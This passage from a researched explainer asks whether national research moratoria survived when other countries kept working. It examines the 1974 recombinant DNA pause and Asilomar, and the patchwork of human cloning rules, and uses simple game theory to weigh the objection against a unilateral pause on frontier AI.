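# Did national research moratoria survive when other countries kept going?

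## What is a research moratorium, and what would count as its surviving?

A research moratorium is a halt to a defined kind of scientific work, agreed or ordered, that lasts until a set date or until a condition is met. A ban, by contrast, has the force of law and no built-in end. Scientists and governments have tried one or the other on recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms), human reproductive cloning (making a baby with the same nuclear DNA as an existing person) and heritable genome editing (changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change). They have also done so with chemical weapons and gain-of-function virology, here meaning work likely to make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. In all five fields, some of those able to do the work stopped or came under pressure to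 stop, while others remained free to continue. Since 2023 campaigners have proposed a halt for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and critics have raised the old objection that a country that stops alone only hands the work to somebody else.

Whether the reply is right depends on what sort of halt one has in mind, and on what one would accept as success.

### Whom a halt binds

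A voluntary halt by scientists binds only those who choose to join it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking "scientists throughout the world" to join them in putting off two types of experiment until someone had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. The letter carried no penalty, but unlike a national law, it was addressed to scientists in every country, and a biologist in Cambridge or Moscow could accept it as easily as one in California.

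A funding pause binds only the work paid for by the funder that declares it. The U.S. Government (2014) announced one on 17 October 2014, withholding new funds from projects reasonably expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the airways, until it adopted a new policy on such research. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The order did not cover laboratories with private or foreign money, which officials could only encourage to pause. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) describes an earlier moratorium on H5N1 bird flu research, which influenza researchers undertook voluntarily in 2012–2013.

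President Bill Clinton had used the same two measures on cloning. In a speech on 4 March 1997 (The White House, *Remarks by the President on Cloning*, 1997), he barred federal agencies from funding the cloning of human beings and asked everyone else to observe a voluntary moratorium while an advisory commission studied the matter. The order to the agencies had no expiry date, while the request to private laboratories had a loose one and was not binding.

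A national ban applies to everyone in the country, regardless of who funds them. Under the UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, anyone who placed in a woman an embryo created by a method other than fertilisation faced up to ten years in prison. (A later statute took over the prohibition.) British courts could not prosecute someone for doing the same thing in a country with no such law.

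A treaty binds the states that join it. Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the U.S. State Department's *CWC Treaty* page, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Domestic law applies the rule to individual chemists. India, for instance, lists Article I among the treaty provisions that "shall have the force of law", in a schedule published by NACWC, its national authority for the convention.

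Treaties also differ in whether they still bind a state when others break them or never sign. The *1925 Geneva Protocol* (1925), the main earlier agreement on gas warfare, bound its parties only "as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that a state attacked with gas could therefore respond in kind, and that no state had any obligation to an enemy that had not signed. Members of the 1993 convention promise to abstain whatever other states do.

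### Research, production, use

A halt can come at different stages between an idea and its application. Berg and colleagues stopped experiments, which is about the earliest stage possible. The Geneva Protocol banned only use in war, so its parties could go on inventing and stockpiling gases. That was partly deliberate. Zanders reports that in 1920 a League of Nations commission of military officers considered going further than a ban on use, but concluded that limits on peacetime production would not restrain use in war and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. A French delegate added that poison gas would be harder to control at the factory than guns, because many of the chemicals used to make it had ordinary commercial uses.

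Limits in reproductive medicine have also mostly applied at a late stage. The British cloning offence was placing the embryo in a woman, so research cloning, which stops at an early embryo, was left to other rules. In March 2019, a group of researchers and ethicists called for a global moratorium on heritable editing, by which they meant using it to start pregnancies. Getz and Dellaire (2019) note in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* that laboratory work on embryos could continue.

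The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records the different limits President Richard Nixon set on chemical and biological weapons on 25 November 1969. Nixon reaffirmed that the United States would not use lethal chemical agents first, but kept a stockpile for retaliation. He gave up all use of biological weapons and confined that programme to defensive research, which could still include studying offensive properties where defence required it.

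A limit on use lets knowledge and materials build up, so anyone who later breaks it has less left to do. A limit on research prevents this buildup but is harder to check, because a laboratory experiment may not leave the casualties and witnesses that a gas attack does. Verification, or checking that another party is keeping to a limit, therefore tends to get harder the earlier the halt comes.

### Three tests of success

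"Did the moratorium work?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

- **Held:** those who accepted the restraint kept to it for as long as it was meant to last. A two-year halt that ends after two years has held, even if everyone goes back to the bench the next morning.
- **Spread:** others able to do the work adopted comparable limits.
- **Undercut:** the restrained work went on elsewhere or in secret, so that the restraint lost some or all of its purpose. Here success means that this did not happen.

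WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for student delegates, makes the global elimination of chemical weapons depend on all states accepting the convention and on those that have joined complying with it. These two conditions closely match spreading and holding. We would not need to ask about undercutting if both were fully met, but acceptance is usually partial.

A moratorium can survive by one measure and fail by another, as an invented case shows. Suppose only eight laboratories in the world can carry out a risky procedure, five in Norland and three in Sudland. Norland's scientists agree to stop for two years while a panel reviews the dangers. All five of their laboratories comply, and the panel reports on time. Sudland's scientists make no such agreement. In the fourteenth month, one of their laboratories completes the procedure and publishes full instructions, with the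 help of two researchers who left Norland because they could not do the work at home. Norland's moratorium held, but it did not spread to Sudland, and if its purpose was to keep the instructions out of circulation, it failed.

Whether a halt was undercut depends on what it was for, and the people who call for one often have several purposes at once. If Norland's scientists had only wanted to avoid an accident in their own crowded capital, the Sudland result would have mattered little to them. The two emigrants matter as well. Offshoring, the moving of restricted work to a place with looser rules, is a different loss from work that Sudland would have done anyway, because the halt itself adds to what happens abroad.

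The evidence for these tests can mislead in two directions. Some research may remain secret, so a finding of "not undercut" is provisional. On the other side, Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how often restraint has succeeded, because they remember failures of arms control better than weapons that were never built. Maas lists dozens of abandoned projects, from radiological "death dust" to nuclear-powered aircraft, but concedes that some were dropped because of cost or doubts about feasibility, which a historian might mistake for caution.

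### The standard objection, as a game

Critics have objected to very different kinds of moratoria on the ground that the research would continue in other countries. When the American funding pause began in 2014, Shea wrote that one possible harm was that gain-of-function research might move to countries with fewer restrictions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium on AI would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

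A simple game shows the logic of the objection. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to stop a line of research or continue it. Each gets 3 if both stop, 1 if both continue, and 0 if it stops while the other continues. Whether the objection holds then depends on what a country gets by continuing alone.

Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to continue the research. If the other country stops, continuing is worth 4 and stopping is worth 3. If the other continues, continuing is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Continuing is better either way, so both continue and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 if they had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually have in mind when they call a moratorium naive. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses these numbers in one of its tables on AI rivalry,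 but goes on to argue that racing is in nobody's interest.

Now lower the value of continuing alone from 4 to 2, perhaps because the work endangers the country that does it. A country that expects the other to stop does best to stop (3 against 2), and one that expects the other to continue does best to continue (1 against 0). Let *p* be the chance that the other stops. Then:

- stopping is worth 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
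- continuing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Stopping is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, or when *p* is greater than one half. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game or stag hunt. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call it a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), and think it accurately describes a race to superintelligent AI. The game has two stable outcomes, both sides stopping and both continuing, and which one occurs depends on what each side believes about the other.

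Finally, suppose continuing alone is still worth 2 but both countries continuing is worth −1, perhaps because a second programme adds a second chance of disaster. Stopping then yields 3 rather than 2 if the other country stops, and 0 rather than −1 if it continues. A country in this position should stop even if it is certain that its rival will continue.

| Game | Both stop | Stop alone | Continue alone | Both continue | Best choice |
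|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Continue, whatever the other does |
| Assurance game | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Stop if the other's chance of stopping exceeds 1/2 |
| Stopping dominant ("harmony") | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | Stop, whatever the other does |

The objection is sound in the first row, conditional in the second and wrong in the third. The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs chosen. If stopping alone were worth −2 in the assurance game, because the country that stopped faced conquest and not just embarrassment, the threshold would be three quarters. Verification can matter so much in an assurance game because it raises *p*. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing for certain that the other side has stopped only makes continuing safer, so the parties need some way to change the payoffs. One way is a credible threat to reply in kind, which lowers the payoff of 4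 for continuing alone. If it lowers that payoff enough, the dilemma becomes an assurance game. The right of retaliation under the Geneva Protocol and the stockpile that Nixon kept both fit this reasoning.

Which row applies can depend on how dangerous the work is to the country doing it. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works this out for superintelligence. If disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. If disaster would be ninety-nine times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern in a fuller model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They consider two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology. By their formulas, pausing is the best response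 to a rival that pauses once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At about 8.9 times, pausing becomes the best response even to a rival that races. The contest is an assurance game between those two thresholds.

Their model also has an outcome that the symmetrical table cannot show, in which a cautious leader pauses and a laggard keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. Real rivals also choose more than once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two AI firms that adjust their speed continuously. In one pattern it studies, the leader goes a chosen distance past what is known to be safe, then waits until either safety research or the rival catches up.

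This arithmetic cannot show which game a given country is in, and neither can the country's behavior. As Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, people may race even when racing does not serve them, because they have misjudged the prize. The payoffs have to come from the details of each case, starting with who stopped and who did not have to.

| Case | Who stopped, or called for a stop | When | Who remained free to continue |
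|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Berg's committee, and scientists who accepted its call | From July 1974 | Any scientist who declined; the call had no legal force |
| Human reproductive cloning | US federal agencies, as funders; the United Kingdom, by law | March 1997; December 2001 | US laboratories with private money, where no other law applied; anyone in a country without a ban |
| Heritable genome editing | Researchers and ethicists, who asked governments to allow no births for a fixed period | March 2019 | Clinics in any country that made no such commitment and had no law of its own; laboratory researchers |
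| Gain-of-function virology | H5N1 influenza researchers, voluntarily; the US government, as funder | 2012–2013; from October 2014 | Laboratories with non-federal or foreign money |
| Chemical weapons | The United States, which stopped making them | 1969 | The Soviet Union and other states; the Geneva Protocol limited only use |

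## Did the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research hold outside the United States?

Scientists in every country were free to ignore Berg's letter, but hardly any seem to have done so. Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, examined the affair in thirty-two countries and concluded that a worldwide voluntary deferral of the experiments "did in fact occur". The pause lasted about seven months. The best-known evasions came later, when detailed safety rules had replaced it and much scientific credit and money depended on the work.

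### From one experiment to a worldwide request

The worry began in 1971, when Berg, a professor at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 caused tumours in newborn hamsters, though it appeared to be safe in people. That summer Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who was teaching there, telephoned Berg to object because he feared that the bacteria might multiply the virus and spread it among people. Berg was not convinced at first, but he gave up the experiment after consulting other scientists. Russell notes that Berg also doubted whether it would work.

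By 1973 the question went well beyond one laboratory, because Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had found a much simpler way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Berg's later remark that the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Boyer described the results at a conference in New Hampshire that June, where seventy-eight of about ninety participants voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences about the hazards. A second vote, on whether to publish the letter, passed by only forty-eight to forty-two.

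The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. The group first agreed to hold an international conference the following February. One member, Norton Zinder, then suggested that if they "had any guts at all" they would ask people to stop the work until the conference. Russell stresses this order because it means the pause was temporary from the start. A biologist in Paris or Tokyo could accept it without permanently giving up a line of research.

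The pause was also narrow. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes the two types of experiment that the letter asked scientists to defer. One was making new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another) that might give bacteria an antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they lacked. The other was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The group asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plans to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, so work on frog genes, for example, could continue.

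About 150 scientists, some sixty of them from twelve other countries, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Nobody had measured the risks, and the discussion stalled for long stretches over how to rank experiments by danger. The way forward was to require stronger containment for experiments that seemed riskier. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist on the organising committee, also championed a second kind of barrier, which was to use bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they might be personally liable for an accident, and this focused their attention. The organisers worked on a draft for most of the night, and the next morning the participants approved it, with four or five voting against.

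Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work could go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. A few experiments remained on hold, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs and cloning genes for toxins.

The pause held until the people who had called it agreed to end it, although neither of the letter's conditions for ending it had been fully met. The evaluation of the hazards had hardly begun. The containment methods were still partly designs because nobody had yet bred and tested the weakened bacteria, and Russell reports that some experiments had to wait about eighteen months in all for them. The people who ended the pause thought the remaining risk was manageable, but some outsiders thought it was too soon. Boston Area Science for the People, an activist group that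 included biologists, complained that the research was restarting before anyone had done the risk assessment.

### Why scientists abroad went along

Foreign scientists had heard about the request before it was published. In May 1974 two members of Berg's group presented the idea in Ghent at a meeting of the European Molecular Biology Organisation (EMBO), an association of scientists from seventeen countries, and found general agreement. In June, after a reading of the draft letter at Cold Spring Harbor, twelve Europeans wrote to EMBO's secretary general asking for urgent attention to the problem. The field was small enough that Roy Curtiss, an American who thought the letter did not go far enough, could send a sixteen-page memorandum on it to about a thousand scientists around the world.

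In Britain the Medical Research Council, which paid for much of the country's molecular biology, turned the request into an instruction. In July 1974 it wrote confidentially to its laboratory directors and stopped all the work that Berg's group had questioned, including the experiments with animal DNA that the Americans had only asked people to weigh carefully. Taylor, in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*, a history by an official of the British safety regulator, confirms that the council told its staff to comply. British officials had reason to be nervous because in 1973 smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory through an infected technician and killed two people visiting another patient on the technician's hospital ward.

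The government's research advisers also set up a working party under Lord Ashby on the day the letter appeared in *Science*. In its report, published a month before Asilomar, the working party said the halt should be "no more than a pause". A second working party, under Robert Williams, then spent a year writing a code of practice. Britain was therefore stricter than the letter required, but equally keen to resume the research.

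In France, a research funder also discouraged the work. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute applied in June 1974 for a grant that would have covered recombinant DNA research. The national research centre approved the money but advised him not to use it for that research, and he postponed it. He and about ten colleagues, who were most of the people in France likely to want to do such experiments, asked the government to set up some form of control.

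Japan's Genetics Society discussed the appeal for a pause in September 1974. After Asilomar, 80% of respondents to a Mitsubishi Life Science Institute poll found the appeal acceptable, and an official committee recommended that no government agency fund the research until a steering committee had ruled on its safety. Three Japanese and five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar. At its close, a Soviet delegate told the meeting that the scientific community could be united even in a politically divided world.

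This evidence shows that people agreed with the request, but not that they obeyed it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, believed that they had complied, based on informal contacts and a search of the journals. Neither would have revealed an experiment that failed or one that somebody kept secret.

The search of the journals was nevertheless a better check on compliance than it might seem. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, observes that the main reward in science was being first to a discovery, and that to claim it a scientist had to publish a full account for others to test. An academic who broke the pause would therefore have had to reveal the violation to get credit for the work. In terms of the games described earlier, this gave each laboratory some assurance that the others were observing the pause, at no cost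 and without inspectors.

The reports of scientists starting early date from after Asilomar. In July 1975 about a hundred scientists met in Oxford while Britain was still waiting for its code of practice. An editorial in *Nature* suggested that attendees had conceded that some scientists had already begun work. By December unconfirmed rumours of secret experiments were circulating in the United States as well. Scientists were evidently losing patience after a year or so, and a longer pause might have looked much less successful.

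The check by publication was also useless against anyone who did not want to publish. Two drafts of the Berg letter urged governments to prevent the use of the techniques in biological weapons, but the group removed that paragraph. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and one of the signatories, later explained that nobody thought their moratorium would stop the CIA or the army. Nor could it be expected to stop the Soviet Union, which was then building up a secret biological weapons programme. Soviet academicians attended Asilomar, which is good evidence about Soviet academic biology but almost no evidence about the country's military laboratories.

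### The rules that spread

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, they combined one scale for the laboratory, from P1 to P4, with another for the bacteria, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, with specified plasmids or bacterial viruses. For EK2 and EK3, researchers had to use versions much less likely to survive an escape, and prove this with data submitted to the NIH. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level on both scales and prohibited some experiments.

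The British code, which the Williams working party published that summer, had four categories. Russell's comparison shows that they did not exactly match the American ones.

| American level | What it added | Nearest British category |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory | None |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations | I, which was stricter |
| P3 | Air flowing inward through the whole laboratory | II |
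| None | – | III |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through glove ports | IV |

The two countries differed more in how they applied the rules. American researchers looked up their experiments in a long list, while in Britain a central committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, judged each proposal separately. Its members included trade unionists and representatives of the public, and scientists were in the minority. From August 1978, British law required laboratories, including those in industry, to give notice of their experiments, and inspectors could enforce it. The NIH guidelines covered only institutions that received federal money for the research.

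By 1980 twenty-eight countries had guidelines, according to a survey that Russell cites, and fifteen of them had adapted the American ones. The Soviet rules drew on both the American and British models and had legal force, and offenders could lose their licence. Japan, which by then had more laboratories in the field than any country except the United States and Britain, sent large groups abroad to study other countries' guidelines before writing its own. EMBO's committee gave European governments technical advice and compared the two models for them. The European Science Foundation, an association of research councils, recommended the British model and warned against mixing the two, partly because laboratories might end up with the weakest requirements of each.

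Many of these governments had waited to see what the Americans and British would do, and copying them took less work than assessing an unknown risk themselves. That helps to explain how the limits spread so fast without a treaty. It also meant that most countries followed the United States and Britain whether those two tightened the limits or relaxed them.

### Going elsewhere

The first American halt after Asilomar was local. In the summer of 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. In July the city council stopped work at Harvard and MIT that needed P3 or P4 containment. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts how the council set a three-month limit on the halt and then extended it by three months. Meanwhile, a board of citizens with no background in the subject, including a nurse, a social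 worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard seventy-five hours of testimony. The board unanimously recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council made the recommendation law in February 1977.

The halt held within Cambridge, and work elsewhere did not defeat it because it was meant largely to protect the city's residents. But researchers could easily leave. Thomas Maniatis, a Harvard biologist, went to Cold Spring Harbor. Victor McElheny, a journalist who had covered Asilomar, writes in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* that Maniatis went there to work under tighter security. Maniatis needed a suitable laboratory and Cambridge would not let anyone use one, so his move was not strictly offshoring.

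The most famous trip of the period is harder to classify because accounts of it differ. In August 1978 Walter Gilbert of Harvard took a team to Porton Down, the British biological warfare establishment, to try to make bacteria produce human insulin. Chira's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper that October, attributed the trip to less stringent British regulations, which would make it a clear case of offshoring. Gilbert's own account, in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, suggests nearly the opposite. He says that working with human DNA required much stricter precautions and that Porton Down had a P4 laboratory the team could use. They changed all their clothes, showered on the way in and out, and kept gas masks nearby.

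Both accounts may be partly right. According to Russell, the British code required more physical containment than the American guidelines did, but it banned no experiment outright and had no fixed scale for weakened bacteria. A team with access to a very secure building might well have found the British rules easier to meet. If so, Gilbert's group was still regulated in England, but through a different mix of precautions. The month's work failed because rat DNA left on the equipment had contaminated the samples, and the team ended up with the code for rat insulin, which they had already cloned.

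Biogen, a biotechnology company founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva. McElheny connects this with a fear among researchers and investors that differing local and national rules would cripple the industry in the United States. The fear was reasonable at the time, since Congress had considered sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 alone. But Switzerland had adopted the NIH guidelines, with a voluntary register, so locating in Geneva did not avoid them. Several of Biogen's founding scientists also already worked in Europe. The case is better evidence that uncertainty about future rules can affect where a company locates than that existing rules drove Biogen out of the United States.

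The Netherlands is the clearest case of research moving abroad. Under pressure from trade unions and left-wing parties, a cautious Dutch government asked for "the greatest possible restraint" and kept hesitating after neighbouring countries had settled their rules. Russell reports that, as a result, nearly all Dutch work used either recombinant DNA that others had isolated and purified abroad or laboratories in other countries. The Netherlands had observed the 1974 pause along with other countries, but once it became noticeably stricter than they were, its scientists went abroad to do the experiments and then returned.

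In 1980 Martin Cline, an American doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA techniques without authorisation to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The NIH guidelines applied abroad when an American institution was involved, and the agency could enforce them against scientists who still wanted its funding. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, recalls in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the agency penalised Cline's current grants and restricted his chances of new ones for three years.

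### Going round the rules at home

Some of the gaps were within the United States. Early in 1977 a team at UCSF, competing with Gilbert's group and others to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid called pBR322. The NIH's advisory committee had endorsed the plasmid, but the director had not yet certified it as the guidelines required. The researchers later said they had destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. *Science* reported the breach that September.

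The danger was probably slight, since the NIH certified the same plasmid within months. The episode is more troubling as a test of enforcement, because the NIH relied on university committees and on scientists' fear of losing grants, and the public learned of this breach from a journalist. Competition between American laboratories, working under rules their own country had written, was enough for restraint to fail here, although people who predict such failures usually point to foreign rivals.

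Genentech, a company founded in 1976, found a legitimate way to avoid the strictest requirements. Its scientists and their partners at the City of Hope, a research hospital in California, chemically built DNA that coded for human insulin instead of taking the gene from human tissue. In September 1978, soon after Gilbert's team failed, Genentech announced that bacteria had made human insulin.

As a private company, Genentech did not have to follow the guidelines, but its use of synthetic DNA mattered more. The organisers of Asilomar had wanted strong precautions for random pieces of DNA from warm-blooded animals because they might contain hidden viruses. DNA that chemists had assembled to a known design could not contain them. Genentech therefore avoided the burden of the rule without taking the risk behind it. This could even count as a success, since the restriction had pushed researchers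 towards a safer method. It would have been a failure if the purpose had been to stop anyone making human proteins in bacteria, but Berg's group had never wanted that.

### Why the rules became looser

In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. Their conclusion undermined much of the original worry, since most experiments used that strain.

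Work on viruses took longer. EMBO scientists proposed an experiment to see whether mice would become infected if given bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and Kenneth Murray of Edinburgh carried it out at Porton Down. John Tooze, then head of EMBO's staff, recalls in a history on EMBO's website that his colleagues thought the American rules had the risks the wrong way round, because whole viruses had evolved to infect animals and the safest place to study their genes was inside a laboratory bacterium. The NIH and EMBO held a joint workshop at Ascot, England, in March 1978. According to Tooze, the Americans arrived anxious to find a way to dismantle the rules they had made.

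The NIH issued revised guidelines that December. They lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted some classes entirely. They also put more outsiders on the committees and set up a procedure for further changes, which then followed roughly every three months. Talbot wrote in 1983 that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard in more than ten years of experiments in thousands of laboratories.

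Evidence was the main reason for the change, but concern about foreign competition also contributed. McElheny writes that American politicians came to accept that biotechnology was an important industry that countries like Japan might take over if the United States mishandled it. In Britain, a parliamentary subcommittee expressed concern in 1979 that controls would put British workers at a disadvantage. Russell found that different countries' guidelines tended to converge, but often only by becoming looser. When the leading countries relaxed their rules, the countries that had copied them did the same. This did little harm because the risks had turned out to be smaller than people feared, but the pressure to relax the rules would have existed even if the risks had been larger.

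### A model, or a special case?

Admirers of Asilomar point out that people rarely act before an accident. Taylor contrasts it with workplace safety, where progress has usually followed disasters. Walters thinks the conference and the NIH rules together delayed the research by two or three years at most, and that accepting this delay was prudent given what people knew in 1975.

Some of those who had signed the letter disagreed. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Cohen said in 1979 that the letter had not really been responsible, because the signers had no indication of a hazard and merely could not rule one out, which was true of almost any experiment. Russell replies that a decision should be judged by what people knew when they made it. That seems right, but it does not fully answer Cohen, because being unable to rule out a danger does not explain why this experiment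 should stop while others continue. Berg's group did have further reasons, since SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and *E. coli* lives in people.

Critics on the other side objected to who had made the decision. Berg chose the participants, nearly all of them working scientists, and many wanted to use the technique. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told them they were not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits, because that was a decision for society. The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked under Gilbert at the time, told the Crimson that people had completely ignored deliberate misuse.

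The NIH committee's next steps lend some support to the charge of self-interest. In July 1975 it produced draft rules weaker than the Asilomar ones, and four members of the subcommittee that prepared them were developing the techniques themselves. But most of the resistance to the draft came from other scientists. About fifty signed a letter of protest, Berg also objected, and by December the committee had adopted rules stricter than Asilomar's. Russell attributes this partly to the members' fear that Congress might take over regulation if they failed.

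The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier. Researchers from rival countries could agree in three and a half days on what sort of air flow a laboratory needed, but they would not have agreed that quickly on the future of human genetics. There have been few comparable pauses since the worldwide halt. Influenza researchers did voluntarily pause their work in 2012–2013, so Distillations slightly overstates the case when its anniversary reassessment says that nobody has repeated the halt in the fifty years since.

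## Why has no one been shown to have cloned a human being?

Scientists have known since 1997 that they can clone an adult mammal, and some countries have never outlawed cloning people. A sect and two fertility doctors have announced that they were trying. Yet no DNA test has confirmed that any child is a clone. Restraint is part of the reason, but a simpler reason until about 2013 was that hardly anyone could keep a cloned human embryo alive for more than a few days.

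### One lamb from 277 eggs

Cloning by nuclear transfer starts with an unfertilised egg. Scientists remove its nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA, and put in the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. If the egg starts to divide as though a sperm had fertilised it, the embryo has the same nuclear DNA as whoever supplied the body cell. In reproductive cloning, someone places the embryo in a womb. In research cloning, which its supporters call therapeutic cloning, scientists stop after a few days and take out stem cells, which can grow into any tissue and would match a patient who had supplied the body cell. Both kinds of cloning use the same laboratory work to make the embryo, which later made it very hard for governments to agree on a rule.

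Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues described the first clone of an adult mammal in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (1997). At the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, they fused udder cells from a six-year-old ewe with 277 emptied eggs. Only 29 developed far enough to transfer, and the team put them into thirteen ewes. One ewe became pregnant and gave birth to Dolly. The success rate was therefore one in 277 eggs, or one in 29 transferred embryos.

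The team also cloned sheep from fetal and embryonic cells. Across all three cell sources, scans found 21 fetuses, and 62% died before birth, compared with an estimated 6% after natural mating. Eight lambs were born alive, and one died within minutes. The bioethics commission that President Clinton had asked for advice concluded that the danger to a cloned child was reason enough to prohibit attempts for now.

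### A patchwork of rules

Clinton's order of March 1997 barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. It was easy to accept because it interrupted almost no existing work. When a reporter asked how much the government was spending on such work, Clinton replied that as far as he knew it was spending nothing, according to the White House transcript. He added that biotechnology firms seemed glad to join a moratorium. Three weeks later their trade association, BIO, put its support in a letter, *Support of Voluntary Moratorium* (1997).

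European governments went further with the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), which prohibits any attempt to create a human being with the same nuclear genes as another, living or dead. Nineteen countries signed it on the first day. Britain was not among them, because it had not yet signed the parent convention on biomedicine, according to the journalist Jeremy Laurance. The protocol does not define "human being", and the Netherlands declared that it took the term to mean someone who has been born, which left room for research on embryos.

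By November 2025, twenty-four countries had ratified the protocol and nine more had signed but not ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Britain, Germany, Russia and the United States had done neither. Counting only the countries that joined the protocol understates how widespread the limits are, since Britain and Germany both have their own laws against reproductive cloning.

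Britain passed its law because of a court case. The government had assumed that its fertility regulator could prevent reproductive cloning by refusing to license it. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the existing statute did not cover embryos made by nuclear transfer, so the regulator had no such power. Parliament closed the gap nineteen days later. The Lords dealt with nearly the whole bill in one day, and the Commons did the same three days later. The bill passed easily because it covered only putting a cloned embryo into a woman, not research.

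The US Congress tried to settle the questions of reproductive and research cloning together, and failed. After Richard Seed, a Chicago scientist, announced in January 1998 that he planned to clone a human being, members of Congress introduced bills to ban or suspend human cloning. Medical organisations, biotechnology companies and many scientists opposed them. *Human Cloning*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 2001), records that the House of Representatives passed a ban on both kinds of cloning in July 2001, by 265 votes to 162. The House passed an essentially identical bill in 2003, but it stalled in the Senate.

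A rival Senate bill would have banned only reproductive cloning, with the same maximum of ten years in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006) describes the arguments over the wider House ban. Supporters argued that if scientists could make cloned embryos at all, somebody would inevitably bring one to birth. Opponents said the ban would hold back medicine and even keep Americans from treatments developed abroad, since it also covered imports of products made from cloned embryos. Both bills would have made it a crime to clone a baby, but neither became law, and Congress has still not passed such a ban.

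American laboratories still faced some restrictions. By April 2006 thirteen states had laws against reproductive cloning, and six of those also banned research cloning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, told researchers in 2001 that they would need its permission to create a person by cloning. The FDA's claim seemed to require that a cloned embryo count as a "drug", and some lawyers doubted that it could. Nobody appears to have tested the point in court.

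### The treaty that nearly everyone wanted

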